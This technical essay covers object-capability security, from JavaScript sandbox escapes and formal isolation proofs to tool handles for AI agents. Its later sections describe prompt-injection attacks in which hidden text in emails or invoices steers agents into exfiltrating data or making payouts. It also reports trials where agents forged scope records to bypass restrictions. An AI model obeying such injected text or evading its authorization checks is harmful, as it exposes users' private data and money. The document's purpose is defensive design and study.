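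A separate process also helps protect the host from crashes, because it can have its own memory limit. In vm2, a script of about 100 bytes can allocate more than 100 megabytes in a single step that the time limit cannot interrupt, which may crash the host.

In exchange, the host gives up direct object sharing, and each call across a process boundary takes longer. vm2's documentation still suggests using the library, alongside other layers of security, for code from vetted authors that needs close, fast interaction with host objects. isolated-vm is faster than a separate process, but its maintainers have stopped adding features, and its users have to keep V8 up to date themselves.

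## What has been proved about isolation and wrappers

vm2's maintainers closed the escapes that researchers reported, but this could not show that the next attack would fail. A proof has to cover every program an attacker might write. It begins with a mathematical definition of the language, which specifies how each step of a program changes memory. It then states a property of the trusted code, such as "the counter never goes down", and shows that the property holds whatever the untrusted code does. The conclusion applies to a real system only as far as that system behaves like the definition.

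### From capability safety to isolation

In *Object Capabilities and Isolation of Untrusted Web Applications* (2010), Maffeis, Mitchell and Taly knew of no proof of confinement based on the actual behavior of programs in E, Joe-E, Emily or W7. They set out to provide one for Cajita, the smaller language inside Caja.

One formal model represents a web page as a list of components from different parties that run one after another. Each step of a component may read or write memory locations. The components are isolated if no component writes to a location that a later one reads, and none performs an action that the page forbids.

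A component's authority is an upper bound on the reads and writes it might perform. Suppose Alice's component has just finished and Bob's has yet to start. A language is authority safe if it obeys two rules:

- Only connectivity begets connectivity. If Alice wrote nothing that Bob has authority to read, Bob's authority stays the same.
- No authority amplification. If she did write something he can read, his authority may grow, but only within this limit:

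```
Bob's authority after ⊆ Bob's before ∪ Alice's before ∪ actions on new locations
```

Capability safety is a stricter property. In a capability-safe language, an analyst can list the capabilities a piece of code holds, and the code's authority is at most what it can reach by following references from them. Maffeis and colleagues proved that capability safety implies authority safety. They also proved that authority safety guarantees isolation if no component initially has authority to write what a later one has authority to read, or to do anything the page forbids.

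They applied these theorems to two subsets of the 1999 version of JavaScript. The core of Cajita is capability safe if Caja's functions for reading and writing properties meet certain conditions. For example, the reading function must never return `eval` or `Function`, and the writing function must change only the property it names. The proof covers Cajita's design, which Maffeis and colleagues worked out from Google's published code and then simplified, so an error in the code could still let a guest escape.

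The other subset, Js, keeps `this` and global variables, which Cajita removes. What a piece of Js code can reach depends on the current values of the global variables, so an analyst cannot make a fixed list of its capabilities. Js is still authority safe. It isolates components by adding a different prefix to each one's variable names and making the properties of built-in objects read-only. A language therefore does not have to follow the object-capability model to isolate components that never interact. The model's advantage is with components that have to cooperate, which this isolation theorem does not cover.

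### Searching ADsafe for leaks

Most pages give their guests something to call. ADsafe gave advertisements a library object for creating and changing page elements. While working out how much authority this library conveyed, Maffeis and colleagues found three ways for an advertisement to escape. One exploited a check much like this:

```
if (tag != "script") {
    return document.createElement(tag);
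}
```

The advertisement passes an object where the library expects text. JavaScript calls the object's `toString` method each time it needs text, and the attacker's method returns "div" when the library checks the text and "script" when it creates the element. The advertisement gets a script element and can run any code in the page. Crockford quickly fixed all three flaws. Maffeis and colleagues also escaped from Facebook's FBJS by changing a property of a built-in function that all applications shared, the kind of change that `lockdown` now prevents.

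Taly, Erlingsson and colleagues (2011), in *Automated Analysis of Security-Critical JavaScript APIs*, built a tool called ENCAP that checks whether an interface can leak a protected object. Their example is a log that guests should be able to add to but not read:

```
const entries = [];
const api = {
    push(x) { entries.push(x); },
    store(i, x) { entries[i] = x; }
};
```

Neither method returns the array, but a guest can still get it:

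```
let stolen;
api.store("push", function () { stolen = this; });
api.push();
```

The programmer meant `store` to write to numbered positions, but here it gives the array a new `push` method. When `api.push` calls that method, JavaScript sets `this` to the array, and the guest keeps a reference to it.

ENCAP looks for such leaks in four steps.

1. It turns each statement of the trusted library into simple facts, such as which variables may refer to which objects.
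2. It adds facts for an attacker who starts with only `api` and may read, store, call and combine everything reachable from it.
3. It applies rules of inference until no new facts appear.
4. It checks whether any of the attacker's variables may refer to a protected object.

The tool ignores the order of statements and merges all calls to the same function, so it may report a leak that cannot happen. Taly and colleagues proved that, within their model, it never misses a real leak. A programmer can avoid some false alarms by marking an index as numeric, which makes the program raise an error if the index is anything else.

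The model is SES-light, a relative of Secure ECMAScript with frozen built-in objects. It has no getters or setters (functions that run when a program reads or assigns a property). Code passed to `eval` must come with a list of the outside variables it may use.

ENCAP found a flaw in ADsafe, which people had already examined for several years, partly with automated tools. The flaw could give an advertisement the `document` object, and with it the whole page. Taly and colleagues repaired the flaw and used ENCAP to prove that the library no longer leaked protected objects to any SES-light program. However, ENCAP checks only for direct references. If the log had a method that erased every entry, a guest could call that method without obtaining the array, and ENCAP would not detect the problem.

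In *ADsafety* (2011), Politz, Eliopoulos and colleagues ran a type checker on ADsafe's actual source code and found several more bugs. The full version of their work, *Type-Based Verification of Web Sandboxes*, showed that one of ADsafe's intended properties did not hold, and proved ADsafe safe after repairs. The researchers now direct readers to the full version, partly because it corrects mistakes in the original paper.

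### Why reachability is too coarse

A proof about a wrapper has to take account of what the wrapper does. Devriese, Birkedal and Piessens (2016), in *Reasoning about Object Capabilities with Logical Relations and Effect Parametricity*, use the example of a ticket dispenser, which in JavaScript might look like this:

```
function makeDispenser() {
    let next = 0;
    return function () {
        const ticket = next;
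        next += 2;
        return ticket;
    };
}
```

Suppose an attacker receives the function that `makeDispenser` returns. Each call adds 2 to `next`, so `next` stays even and never falls. But under the definition used by Maffeis and colleagues, the attacker can reach `next` by holding the function, so the attacker's authority includes writing any value to it.

A language can satisfy the earlier definition of capability safety and still make wrappers useless, so no proof from the reachability rules alone can show that wrappers work. Devriese and colleagues imagine adding an operation called `deepInspect`, which returns every reference that a function holds. The reachability rules would still be true, because the attacker could already reach `next`. But the attacker could now take the reference and overwrite the number.

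They reason instead about the effects that code can cause. Suppose untrusted code receives a function called `shout`, which converts text to capitals and prints it. They prove that the code can print only capitals.

1. They define the acceptable effects, in this case printing capitals and nothing else.
2. They check that controlling references could enforce this definition. Doing nothing must be acceptable, and so must one acceptable action followed by another.
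3. They prove that each value the code receives causes only acceptable effects, whatever acceptable argument the code passes to it.

Their main theorem guarantees that any program starting with only those values causes only acceptable effects. They call this effect parametricity. It has limits. For example, no policy of this kind can make untrusted code return a particular answer, because no choice of references could force it to.

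For shared memory, Devriese and colleagues specify how each data structure may change and which of those changes each component may make. They use this to show that an advertisement can alter only its own part of a page. In another example, one component may only add items to a stack and another may only remove them. These limits hold only if the stack rejects references. Otherwise, the first component could put its own `push` function on the stack, and the second could remove it and use it to add items, much as in Boebert's attack.

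### Robust safety and sealed boxes

Devriese and colleagues verified particular programs that use wrappers. In *Robust and Compositional Verification of Object Capability Patterns*, Swasey, Garg and Dreyer (2017) wanted to prove a wrapper correct once and reuse the result in proofs about any program that contains it.

Their goal is robust safety, which means that no assertion in the trusted program ever fails, whatever untrusted code runs with it. An assertion is a condition that must be true whenever the program reaches it. The untrusted code may not contain assertions, since it could assert something false, and it may not start with references to the trusted program's private memory.

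A value is shareable if no code can extract a reference to private memory from it. Swasey and colleagues call such values "low-integrity". They developed a logic for reasoning about object-capability programs and showed that a program is robustly safe if it can be proved in this logic to give out only shareable values. They checked all their results with Coq, a program that verifies each step of a proof.

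Even a read-only wrapper, such as a function that returns the contents of a private location, is shareable only if those contents are always shareable. The function can safely return a number, for example, but not a reference to another private location. A read-only directory that returns ordinary file objects breaks this condition.

Sealing lets trusted code give out a box whose contents are not shareable. The programmer chooses a rule that everything the code seals must satisfy, and the code can rely on that rule when it opens a box returned by untrusted code. For example, if a library represents an interval as a sealed pair of numbers with the smaller one first, any box the library can open contains numbers in that order.

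Swasey and colleagues found a flaw in sealers whose boxes run code, like the E sealer with a tray described earlier. An attacker who holds genuine boxes for the intervals 5 to 9 and 1 to 3 can build a fake box that opens the first box on one use and the second on the next. A program that reads the lower end and then the upper end gets 5 and 3. ADsafe's check on element names failed in the same way, because the value changed between two uses. A program can avoid the problem by opening the box once and sealing the contents in a new box. Swasey and colleagues recommend making each box a fresh memory location listed in a private table, so that opening it always gives the same contents.

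### The conditions for a safe caretaker

Their caretaker protects a condition that must be true whenever Bob has access. In the table, R stands for this condition.

| Alice's action | What she must prove | What she gets |
|---|---|---|
| Wrap a function | If R is true and the argument is shareable, the function returns only a shareable value and leaves R true | A wrapper she can give to Bob |
| Switch the caretaker on | R is true | Bob's wrappers work |
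| Switch it off | The caretaker was on | R is true, and she alone controls the memory it concerns |

Suppose R is "the number is even". Alice gives Bob wrapped functions for reading and writing a private number, and the write function rejects odd numbers. Occasionally, Alice switches off the caretaker, asserts that the number is even, sets it to 1 and then to 0, and switches the caretaker back on.

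If Bob tries to write 7, the function rejects it. The wrapper is off while the number is 1, so he can't read it then. If he starts a call just before Alice switches the wrapper off, a lock makes her wait until the call finishes, so he can't change the number while she is using it. The distributed caretaker that Stefan and Mitchell examined failed because it did not coordinate the switch and the forwarding code in this way. The proof covers every sequence of calls Bob could make, including calls from several threads at once.

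The condition for wrapping a function also prevents Carol from leaking a reference to herself by returning it. If Carol is private, a method that returns her does not return a shareable value, so Alice cannot complete the proof. This turns Miller's informal requirement that Carol not give herself away into a condition that Coq can check.

### A membrane without an off switch

Swasey and colleagues build their membrane from two conversions for memory locations, one for each direction. The membrane extends these conversions to every kind of value in the language, wrapping functions much as Miller's membrane wraps objects. They proved that if the conversions turn private locations into shareable ones and back, the membrane does the same for all values.

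In the main example, each private location has a shareable copy. Bob can change the copy freely, and Alice decides whether to apply his change to the original. This lets her add a check to an old interface without forcing existing clients to change their code.

The proof shows that private locations stay on Alice's side, but it does not cover revocation, because this membrane, unlike Miller's, has no single command that cuts every connection made through it. A JavaScript membrane must also guarantee that a location gets the same copy each time it crosses. The code here is meant to ensure this, but the specification does not guarantee it.

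### Whitelists that stay with a capability

A shareable wrapper is safe whoever holds it, so these proofs do not rule out Bob passing it on. Critics of capabilities have long objected to this freedom to share. Dimoulas, Moore and colleagues (2014), in *Declarative Policies for Capability Control*, respond by attaching a list of permitted users to the capability.

One example is a page with a to-do list and a deadline manager that both store data in the browser. A component called VirtualStore should give each of them access to only its own entries, but a bug in VirtualStore could return the browser's whole storage object to the to-do list.

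1. When the page creates the storage capability, it attaches a list that contains only VirtualStore.
2. Each time the capability passes from one component to another, the language adds a wrapper, which can carry a further list.
3. When a component tries to use the capability, the language checks that the component is on every list.

The to-do list now holds the storage object but gets an error when it tries to use it. The error also names the component at fault. If VirtualStore had passed the object on with a list that wrongly included the to-do list, the error would name VirtualStore.

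These lists restrict who may use a capability, but not who may hold it or pass it on. Dimoulas and colleagues point out that the wrappers could instead check the list whenever the capability passes between components, and so also restrict which components can receive it.

Either way, a permitted component can still use the capability on somebody else's behalf, as Alice did when she wrote Bob's text to the password file. On the example page, the deadline manager displays advertisements, and an advertising service might influence what the manager stores. Dimoulas and colleagues therefore add a second kind of list, which names the components that may influence how a capability is used. A type checker traces this influence through the code and rejects programs that break the policy. They proved that replacing the code of components outside the list doesn't change how the program uses the protected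 capability, provided both versions of the program pass the checker and finish.

This partly answers the critics. Limiting influence requires many annotations in the code. The lists also bring back a problem with access lists, since someone has to decide what counts as a component and predict which components will need access.

### Practical flaws and the limits of the models

All of these results depend on simplified languages and assume that the language engine works correctly. None covers information that leaks through timing.

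| Result | Language | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Maffeis and colleagues | Core Cajita and Js | Caja's actual code, and components that cooperate |
| Taly and colleagues | SES-light | Harm done without a direct reference |
| Devriese and colleagues | A core of JavaScript | Exceptions and prototypes |
| Swasey and colleagues | A small language with functions, memory and threads | JavaScript's own features |
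| Dimoulas and colleagues | A small typed language | Memory that programs can change |

Many of the escapes in earlier sections came through these gaps. In Caja, guest code escaped because the parser and the browser interpreted the same text differently, whereas in the models each program has one meaning. The `ses` shim leaked names because its maintainers had relied on an outdated language rule. vm2's guests reached host objects through promises and WebAssembly, which none of these models includes. The flaw in isolated-vm was a memory error in code that such proofs assume is correct.

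Taming errors, such as the bad entries in E's list of Java methods, are closer to the ADsafe leaks that these tools found. But to check a tamed interface, a tool needs an accurate description of every library method behind it. For the browser's page objects, Taly and colleagues avoided this work by assuming that every method returns `document`, the worst case. This assumption can't hide a leak, but it means the tool must treat even harmless methods as dangerous.

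## Whether a tool handle given to an AI agent is a capability

The proofs in the previous section concern programs that hold references. A language model holds no references, since it only produces text that another program acts on. A tool handle is whatever an agent uses to invoke an external action, and whether it works as an object capability depends on how the program acting on the model's text interprets it.

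### One tool call from text to effect

Suppose a user asks an assistant about a message in their mailbox. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the general sequence of steps for tools that run in the application's own code.

1. The application sends the model the user's request and a list of tools. Each tool has a name and a schema that specifies its arguments.
2. The model writes a structured request:

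```
{ "name": "read_message", "arguments": { "id": "4182" } }
```

3. The application extracts the name and the argument and runs its own `read_message` function.
4. That function contacts the mail service with a credential that the application stores and the model never sees.
5. The application adds the message to the conversation and sends everything back to the model, which may then request another tool.

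Prompt injection becomes possible at step 5. Any instructions an attacker hid in message 4182 can influence the model's next tool call, which the application will run with the same credential.

### How MCP pools authority

Many AI applications get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting them to outside services. Each service runs a server that offers tools. The application, called the host, creates a separate client to talk to each server. MCP uses "capability" to mean an optional feature that a client or server supports, which is unrelated to object capabilities.

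Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) specifies that servers should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into one another, but the host combines their results in one context for the model. The model can copy a query from a hostile email into a call to the database server, then copy the answer into a new email. The context has the same effect as the shared mutable object that let Bob and Carol get around a membrane.

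Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) describes the client's authority as the union of what all its servers allow. If a user connects servers for files, a database, email and shell commands, text in an email can lead to a shell command. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) gives the example of a customer who uses a support request to tell the agent to collect all the logs it can access and upload them to the attacker's site. The agent has access to the company's data warehouse, which the customer cannot reach.

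Such an attack needs a tool that reads outside text, a tool that reads private data and a tool that sends data out. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) examined 1,360 MCP servers and found that 370 had at least one such tool, but only two had all three kinds. For most of the others, an attacker would need the user to have connected several servers to the same agent.

A client can also accumulate authority within one server. If the server does not indicate which permissions a client needs, Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* has the client request every permission the server lists and leaves the user to decide. When a later operation needs more, the client requests the new permissions together with the old ones.

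### The tool call against the object-capability rules

The model can write any tool name, including one it read in an email, but the application looks the name up in the table of tools it gave this agent and returns an error if it isn't listed. Unix file descriptors work similarly. Any program can write the number 3, but the system looks it up in that program's own table of open files. The model therefore cannot gain a tool by inventing a name, though it can gain access to a message by inventing a message number, because `read_message` fetches any message the stored credential covers.

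The call therefore separates designation from permission, as `cp` does when given file names. The number 4182 designates a message, and the credential supplies the permission.

MCP deliberately separates naming something from having authority to use it. The July 2026 revision removed sessions, so a server that needs to remember a shopping cart returns an identifier such as `bsk_a1b2c3`, which the model includes in later calls (Model Context Protocol, 2026). *Tools* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) advises that, where users log in, "a handle is a name, not a capability", and that the server should check the caller's authorization every time. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026) explains that these identifiers will end up in chat logs and in prompts for other agents, so knowing one should not be enough to use it. The check keeps other users out but does not detect when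 the user's own agent is following a stranger's instructions.

The rule that authority spreads only by introduction also fails. An attacker with no access to message 4182 can still write its number in an email, and the agent can then fetch the message.

Withholding an identifier from an agent also doesn't reliably prevent the agent from using it. Alexander describes an agent that starts several subagents, gives them a shared shopping cart, and has each create its own browser. If they all use the same user's credential and the server checks only the user, a subagent that learns another's browser identifier can control that browser.

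Tool calling comes closest to following the object-capability rule that new code starts with no authority. A model starts with no tools and gets only those the application lists. Applications that use MCP usually lose this advantage by offering the model every tool from every connected server, whatever the task.

### Four kinds of handle

A designer can choose what the model writes and what the surrounding program does with it.

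| Handle | What the model writes | Where the permission comes from | What an outsider gains from a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool name | `read_message` and an argument | The application's credential | Nothing without access to the application |
| Bearer token | A long random string | The string itself | Everything the token allows |
| Opaque identifier resolved outside the model | `folder_1` | An entry in the application's table for this task | Nothing without access to the application |
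| Program object | Code that uses a variable, such as `folder` | A reference in the running code's scope | Nothing, since the name has no meaning elsewhere |

A bearer token gives access to whoever presents it. Like the Swiss numbers that E uses between machines, it both designates a resource and grants permission to use it, and an attacker cannot feasibly guess a good one. For servers without logins, Alexander recommends tokens with at least 128 random bits and a limited lifetime, because these servers have nothing else to check. But the token is text in the model's context. Injected text can make the model copy the token into an email, and the attacker can then use it from another machine, even after the agent has stopped.

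An opaque identifier avoids this if the application looks it up in a table belonging to one task. An agent that writes `folder_2` gets nothing unless that table has an entry for it. MCP's security guidance recommends a table keyed by user, which is less strict because any agent working for the same user could use the identifier.

When the tool handle is a program object, the model writes code and an interpreter runs it in an environment the host has set up, as in the research system TACIT. The model still produces only text, but the running code holds real references, and the language can enforce the rules for passing them on.

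The form of a handle matters less than what its arguments can select. A `read_invoices` tool that takes no arguments gives the same access as an opaque identifier for the invoice folder. If an object has a `read(path)` method that accepts any path, the agent can read everything the underlying credential can read.

### The audit of LangChain, LlamaIndex and Stripe's toolkit

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, June 2026) examines what three widely used toolkits do by default after a model writes a tool call. In the title, "capability gate" means a control over which tools the agent is offered, so the audit does not test object capabilities.

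LangChain and its companion LangGraph look up the tool by name, usually check that the arguments have the right form, and run it. LlamaIndex also looks up the tool by name and passes it the model's arguments. Stripe's Agent Toolkit, which handles payments, limits the available actions and relies on the permissions of the developer's Stripe key. Within those limits, it forwards the amount, customer and other values the model supplied. By default, none of the three checks whether the model's values are authorized, though developers can add a check or require human approval.

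To demonstrate the gap, Mellafe Zuvic connected LangChain to a simulated merchant account and supplied a fixed tool call to change the payout account to an attacker's. LangChain ran the call, and a companion test showed the same gap in LlamaIndex. The same LangChain call failed when it had to pass through ScopeGate, a control that Mellafe Zuvic wrote, before running. ScopeGate compares the tool and its arguments with a policy that the operator stores outside the model's reach, and blocks anything the policy does not cover.

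| Test of ScopeGate | Result |
|---|---|
| 48 prepared attempts to get around it | None succeeded |
| A model that attacked it for 40 rounds and saw the reasons for each refusal | 29 unauthorized calls, all refused |
| 10 legitimate runs | No wrongful refusals |
| 10 runs of a payment agent using the model Latam-GPT | 10 unauthorized payouts attempted, all refused |

The finding about the toolkits is the stronger part of the audit, because anyone can check it against the public code. The fixed call shows what LangChain does with a malicious request, but not how often a model would write one. In a companion benchmark by the same author, 12 cheaper models attempted the unauthorized action in 60% of trials on average, and 15 flagship models in 19%. Newer models may have different rates, but a toolkit that runs every call it receives will still run any unauthorized calls they make.

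The evidence for ScopeGate is weaker. Its author also designed the attacks and ran the tests. An earlier version accepted "not a number" as a payment amount, because a check for amounts above the limit does not catch a value that is neither above nor below it. The prepared attacks exposed this bug, but other attacks might have exposed more. Ten legitimate runs are too few to reliably estimate how often ScopeGate wrongly refuses a request, since a control that wrongly blocked one run in five would still allow ten in a row about 11% of the time. The audit did not cover the internals of Stripe's remote MCP server, which may have further checks.

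ScopeGate's list of approved accounts is also an access list, and it has the same weakness that a tighter access list would have left in Hardy's compiler. If the list contains two merchants' accounts, injected text can replace one with the other and the check will still pass. A narrower handle would have the right account built in and accept only an amount.

### Checking a name and removing it

*The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2026) compares two designs for a tool in a service that stores many customers' data, such as hotel reservations. One accepts a hotel's identifier and checks that the user may see that hotel. The other has no such argument and gets the hotel from the user's verified credential.

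The study ran 373 trials with eight model configurations. In 41 trials of the first version, the agent had a plausible pretext for reading data outside its task. It tried to do so in 26 of them, and the service returned the data every time. The access check worked correctly, because the user was also entitled to see the other hotels' data. With the argument removed from the tool, the model could not make that request through it.

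Even with the argument removed, an agent that could alter the record of which hotels it was working for got around the restriction in 12 of 56 trials by forging that record. Baig and colleagues conclude that the record needs cryptographic protection. The application must also close other routes to the data, such as direct database access.

Their formal security goal requires only that an agent stay within the hotels its user may see. The version with the checked argument meets that goal, so the version without the argument is an improvement only if the agent's scope is narrower than its user's. If a user manages fifty hotels and the agent's credential covers all fifty, all fifty are exposed with or without the argument.

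### A mailbox of 10,000 messages

Suppose an assistant must summarize one mail folder and answer one thread. The mailbox contains 10,000 messages, and the user has 500 contacts. The folder holds 40 messages, and the thread holds 6 others, which the user and two other people all received.

Mail services rarely offer permissions this narrow. Google's list for Gmail includes permissions to view all the user's messages and to send email as the user. None is limited to a single folder or thread, although some add-on permissions cover only the open message. Google's own MCP server for Gmail is narrower in one respect, since Google lists creating drafts among its actions but not sending. It can still search the user's mail.

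The application can build the narrower handles itself by wrapping the full interface, here called `mail`:

```
const folder = harden({
    read() { return mail.textOfFolder("Invoices"); }
});
const people = ["ana@example.com", "ben@example.com"];
const thread = harden({
    read() { return mail.textOfThread("T17"); },
    reply(text) { mail.send(people, "T17", text); }
});
```

The model can request these three operations and supply the text of a reply, but it cannot choose a folder, a thread or a recipient. The recipients must be fixed in advance, because if `reply` took the address from the latest message, an attacker could set that message's reply address and receive the answer.

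The table compares these handles with a full interface that can read, send and delete.

| What injected text could reach | Full mail interface | Two narrow handles |
|---|---|---|
| Messages the agent can read | 10,000 | 46 |
| Contacts it can write to | 500 | 2 |
| Messages it can delete | 10,000 | 0 |
| Possible disclosures of one message to one contact | 10,000 × 500 = 5,000,000 | 46 × 2 = 92 |

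The figures for the full interface are too low, because it can also send mail to strangers, including the attacker. The figure of 92 is slightly too high, because 12 of those disclosures would send Ana or Ben a thread message they already have. The other 80 could reveal something from the folder.

These counts measure how many messages the agent can reach, but the harm depends on what the messages contain. The 40 invoices might be the most sensitive messages in the mailbox. The wrapper also still holds the broad credential, so a bug in its code could expose all 10,000 messages.

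### Two handles in one context

The 80 remaining disclosures illustrate the main objection to treating tool handles as a solution. Suppose Ben has also sent an invoice with hidden instructions to include the other invoices in the assistant's next reply to him. The model reads the folder through one handle and sends the reply through the other. Both calls are within its authority, and Ben receives the other 39 invoices.

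Semgrep's essay says there are "no confused deputies" under object capabilities. Separate references were enough to prevent this problem in Hardy's compiler because fixed code chose between them, but a model chooses again at every step, and any text it has read can influence the choice. Baig and colleagues add that testing cannot rule out failure, since a run of successful trials only limits the likely failure rate. David C likewise argues that developers can fix a classic confused deputy but can only reduce the risk and impact when the deputy is a language model.

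The objection is correct about influence, but object-capability security does not require every holder of a reference to behave well. A designer can treat the model like the Solitaire game, as untrusted code that might do anything its handles allow. An attacker who completely controls the model still cannot use the narrow handles to read the other 9,954 messages or write to the other 498 contacts.

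That limit must include what the agent can cause through other agents. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a user who authorizes an agent to summarize invoices from an inbox. One message requests a payment, and the agent passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that the user allowed only reading. The finance agent has a valid credential and pays. The first agent therefore had authority to make payments without permission to make them.

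The application could reduce the damage further by giving `folder` to one model and `thread` to another, with no shared context. The invoices then could not reach Ana or Ben through a reply, provided the summary goes only to the user and the program displaying it does not load links automatically. This works because the two tasks are independent. If the user wants the reply to quote an invoice, something has to carry information from the folder to the thread.

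David C relays a stricter rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model processing a party's text keeps only that party's privileges. Applied literally, the rule would prevent one model from summarizing the whole folder, because the sender of one invoice has no right to read the others. The application would have to summarize each message separately.

Narrow handles are enough when the user can accept the worst result that any combination of them allows. If Ana and Ben may see the invoices anyway, the main remaining risks are a misleading summary and a bad reply, and the user can read the reply before it goes out. Narrow handles are not enough when the task itself requires the dangerous power. An assistant that updates a merchant's payout account from emailed requests has to accept new account numbers from email. Restricting it to one merchant protects the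 others, but an attacker could still redirect that merchant's money. David C advises that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

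## Agents that write code in a capability-safe language

When an agent's tool handle is a program object, the model writes a program instead of making a series of separate tool calls. If a user wants a list of the unpaid invoices in a folder, an application using ordinary tool calls copies every invoice into the model's context. The model can instead write a loop that reads the folder and returns a short list of the unpaid ones. Varda, Pai and Gupta report in *Sandboxing AI agents, 100x faster* that turning an MCP server into a programming interface can cut the number of tokens (the units of text a model processes) by 81%.

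The design also matters for security, because a language can control which references a program uses and what it does with them. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes TACIT, a system built at EPFL in Lausanne on the programming language Scala 3. TACIT is an MCP server, so existing agents can use it without changes.

1. The agent sends a piece of Scala code as the argument of a tool call.
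2. The Scala compiler checks the code. If the check fails, none of the code runs, and the agent receives the error messages and can try again.
3. If the check succeeds, TACIT runs the code. The code can reach files, the network and other programs only through TACIT's library.
4. TACIT sends the printed output back to the agent.

Odersky and colleagues treat the model as a possible attacker but trust the compiler, the library and the software that runs the checked code. An agent that keeps its usual shell and file tools could bypass the checks, so the project's documentation, lampepfl's *TACIT*, recommends turning those tools off.

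### Capabilities in the type of a function

In E, someone who receives a function can't tell from outside which references it holds. Scala's capture checking records them in the function's type:

```
val f = access("notes.txt")
val save  = (s: String) => f.write(s)      // String ->{f} Unit
val shout = (s: String) => s.toUpperCase   // String -> String
```

The type `String ->{f} Unit` describes a function that takes text, returns no useful value, and may use the file `f`. The names in braces are the capture set, an upper bound on the capabilities the function can use. `shout` has an empty capture set, so it is a pure function that can compute a result but cannot write a file, print or contact the network. The compiler works out these sets and rejects code that uses a capability its declared type does not allow.

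TACIT's library uses capture sets to limit how long a program can keep access to a directory. The function `requestFileSystem` creates a file-system object, passes it to a block of code, and returns the block's result. A program might try to keep the object for later:

```
val later = requestFileSystem("/data") { fs =>
    () => fs.access("report.txt").read()
}
later()
```

The block returns a function that would read the file afterwards, instead of reading it directly. That function has the type `() ->{fs} String`, but `fs` exists only inside the block, so the type of the block's result cannot include it, and the compiler rejects the program. Because no usable reference leaves the block, Alice doesn't have to remember to switch off a wrapper, as she would with a caretaker. But the end of the block is fixed in the code, so she cannot use this mechanism to cut off a block that is still running.

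The library, rather than the compiler, checks the path while the program runs and raises an error if the path lies outside `/data`. The agent chooses which directory to request by writing its name as text. The early documentation lists no setting that limits this choice, so `requestFileSystem` is closer to `cp`, which works from file names, than to `cat`. The later documentation, copied in Glama's *TACIT*, describes an outer limit on directories, which defaults to the folder the server runs in, and optional limits on commands and network hosts.

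### Data a program can process but not reveal

Files that the operator has marked as secret come back in a wrapper called `Classified`. Its `map` method applies a function to the contents and wraps the result, but accepts only pure functions. The compiler accepts this program:

```
requestFileSystem("/project") {
    val contract = readClassified("secrets/contract.txt")
    val summary = chat(contract.map(c => s"Summarize this: $c"))
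    writeClassified("secrets/summary.txt", summary)
}
```

The function passed to `map` only joins two pieces of text. `chat` sends the joined text to a second model and wraps the answer. The operator trusts this second model, which has no tools. The agent's own model, which may run on another company's servers, never receives the contract or the summary.

The compiler rejects this one:

```
requestFileSystem("/project") {
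    val key = readClassified("secrets/github.txt")
    key.map { k => println(s"Key: $k") }
}
```

Printing requires the capability `io`, so the function has the type `String ->{io} Unit`, but `map` requires `String -> Unit`. The compiler reports that the capability "cannot flow into capture set {}", so the program never reads the file. If the agent prints the wrapped key itself, it sees `Classified(****)`, while an output channel that only the user can read shows the real text.

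This addresses a problem that narrow handles did not solve in the mailbox example, where the model could read invoices through one handle and send them to Ben through another. If the folder returned wrapped text, the model could not put an invoice in a reply, because `reply` accepts only plain text. The model would also never see the instructions hidden in Ben's invoice. The trusted model would still read them and might write a misleading summary, but it could not act on them. However, the user could no longer ask for a reply that quotes an invoice unless the operator added a way to release that text.

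According to a warning in the later documentation, the wrapper "protects confidentiality, not integrity". Unless the operator disables such writes, an agent can overwrite a secret file, such as the list of keys accepted for login to the machine, with wrapped text of its own. The later version also lets a program send wrapped data to a permitted network host, so that an agent can log in to a service with a password it can't read. If that host lets strangers retrieve what other people post, an attacker might have a secret sent there.

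### Safe mode and global capabilities

Ordinary Scala offers several ways to bypass the compiler's tracking of capabilities. For example, a programmer can use a cast to assert that a value has a different type. Scala's *Safe Mode* describes a subset of the language for agents' code that forbids unchecked casts, reflection and annotations that silence the compiler's checks. The subset also forbids global objects unless their own code is safe. Scala's designers, like Joe-E's, created their subset mostly by removing features.

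Programs can still throw exceptions, because any program can run out of memory or divide by zero. As in Joe-E, an exception cannot carry a capability, but it can carry ordinary data, including a secret. TACIT therefore catches exceptions and turns them into values it can wrap.

The early version of TACIT searched the agent's code for forbidden patterns instead of using the compiler's safe mode. Caja's attackers defeated this kind of check by spelling a name differently. TACIT's later documentation lists the compiler's check as on by default.

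Unlike the classical model, TACIT allows global capabilities. E has none, because any code that knew the name of a global capability could use it. Scala's types give the compiler a second way to control access. Suppose `Console.out` is a global object that prints to the screen. The function `() => Console.out.println("hi")` has the type `() ->{Console.out} Unit`, so it isn't pure, even though nobody passed it a reference. A global object that uses `Console` must declare this too.

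They are allowed because the classical model is harder to apply to existing code. In that model, the host passes every capability to the program's starting point, and each function passes on what the next one needs. Odersky and colleagues point out that this usually means restructuring the code.

The tradeoff is weaker loader isolation. New code can use every global capability in its environment, except where a type requires a pure function or a particular capture set. To determine what the code can do, a reviewer must therefore check those types as well as the references the host passed in.

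### Testing TACIT with and without the wrapper

Odersky and colleagues built a sample software project with a folder of API keys, a database and confidential documents. They paired 12 ordinary tasks, such as listing the functions described in a README file, with 10 prompt injections, for 120 trials. The injections included notes in code comments, fake error messages and ready-made Scala code that read the secrets. In 11 further trials, the user's own request was malicious. In five of these the user asked for secrets outright, and in six the user gave a pretext, such as an emergency password change.

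Two models each ran all 131 trials twice, once with the secrets wrapped and once with the same secrets in plain text. A trial counted as a leak if any secret appeared in the agent's output.

| Model and type of trial | Leaks with the wrapper | Leaks without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, injections | 0 of 120 | 0 of 120 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, malicious requests | 0 of 11 | 2 of 11 |
| MiniMax M2.5, injections | 0 of 120 | 3 of 120 |
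| MiniMax M2.5, malicious requests | 0 of 11 | 8 of 11 |

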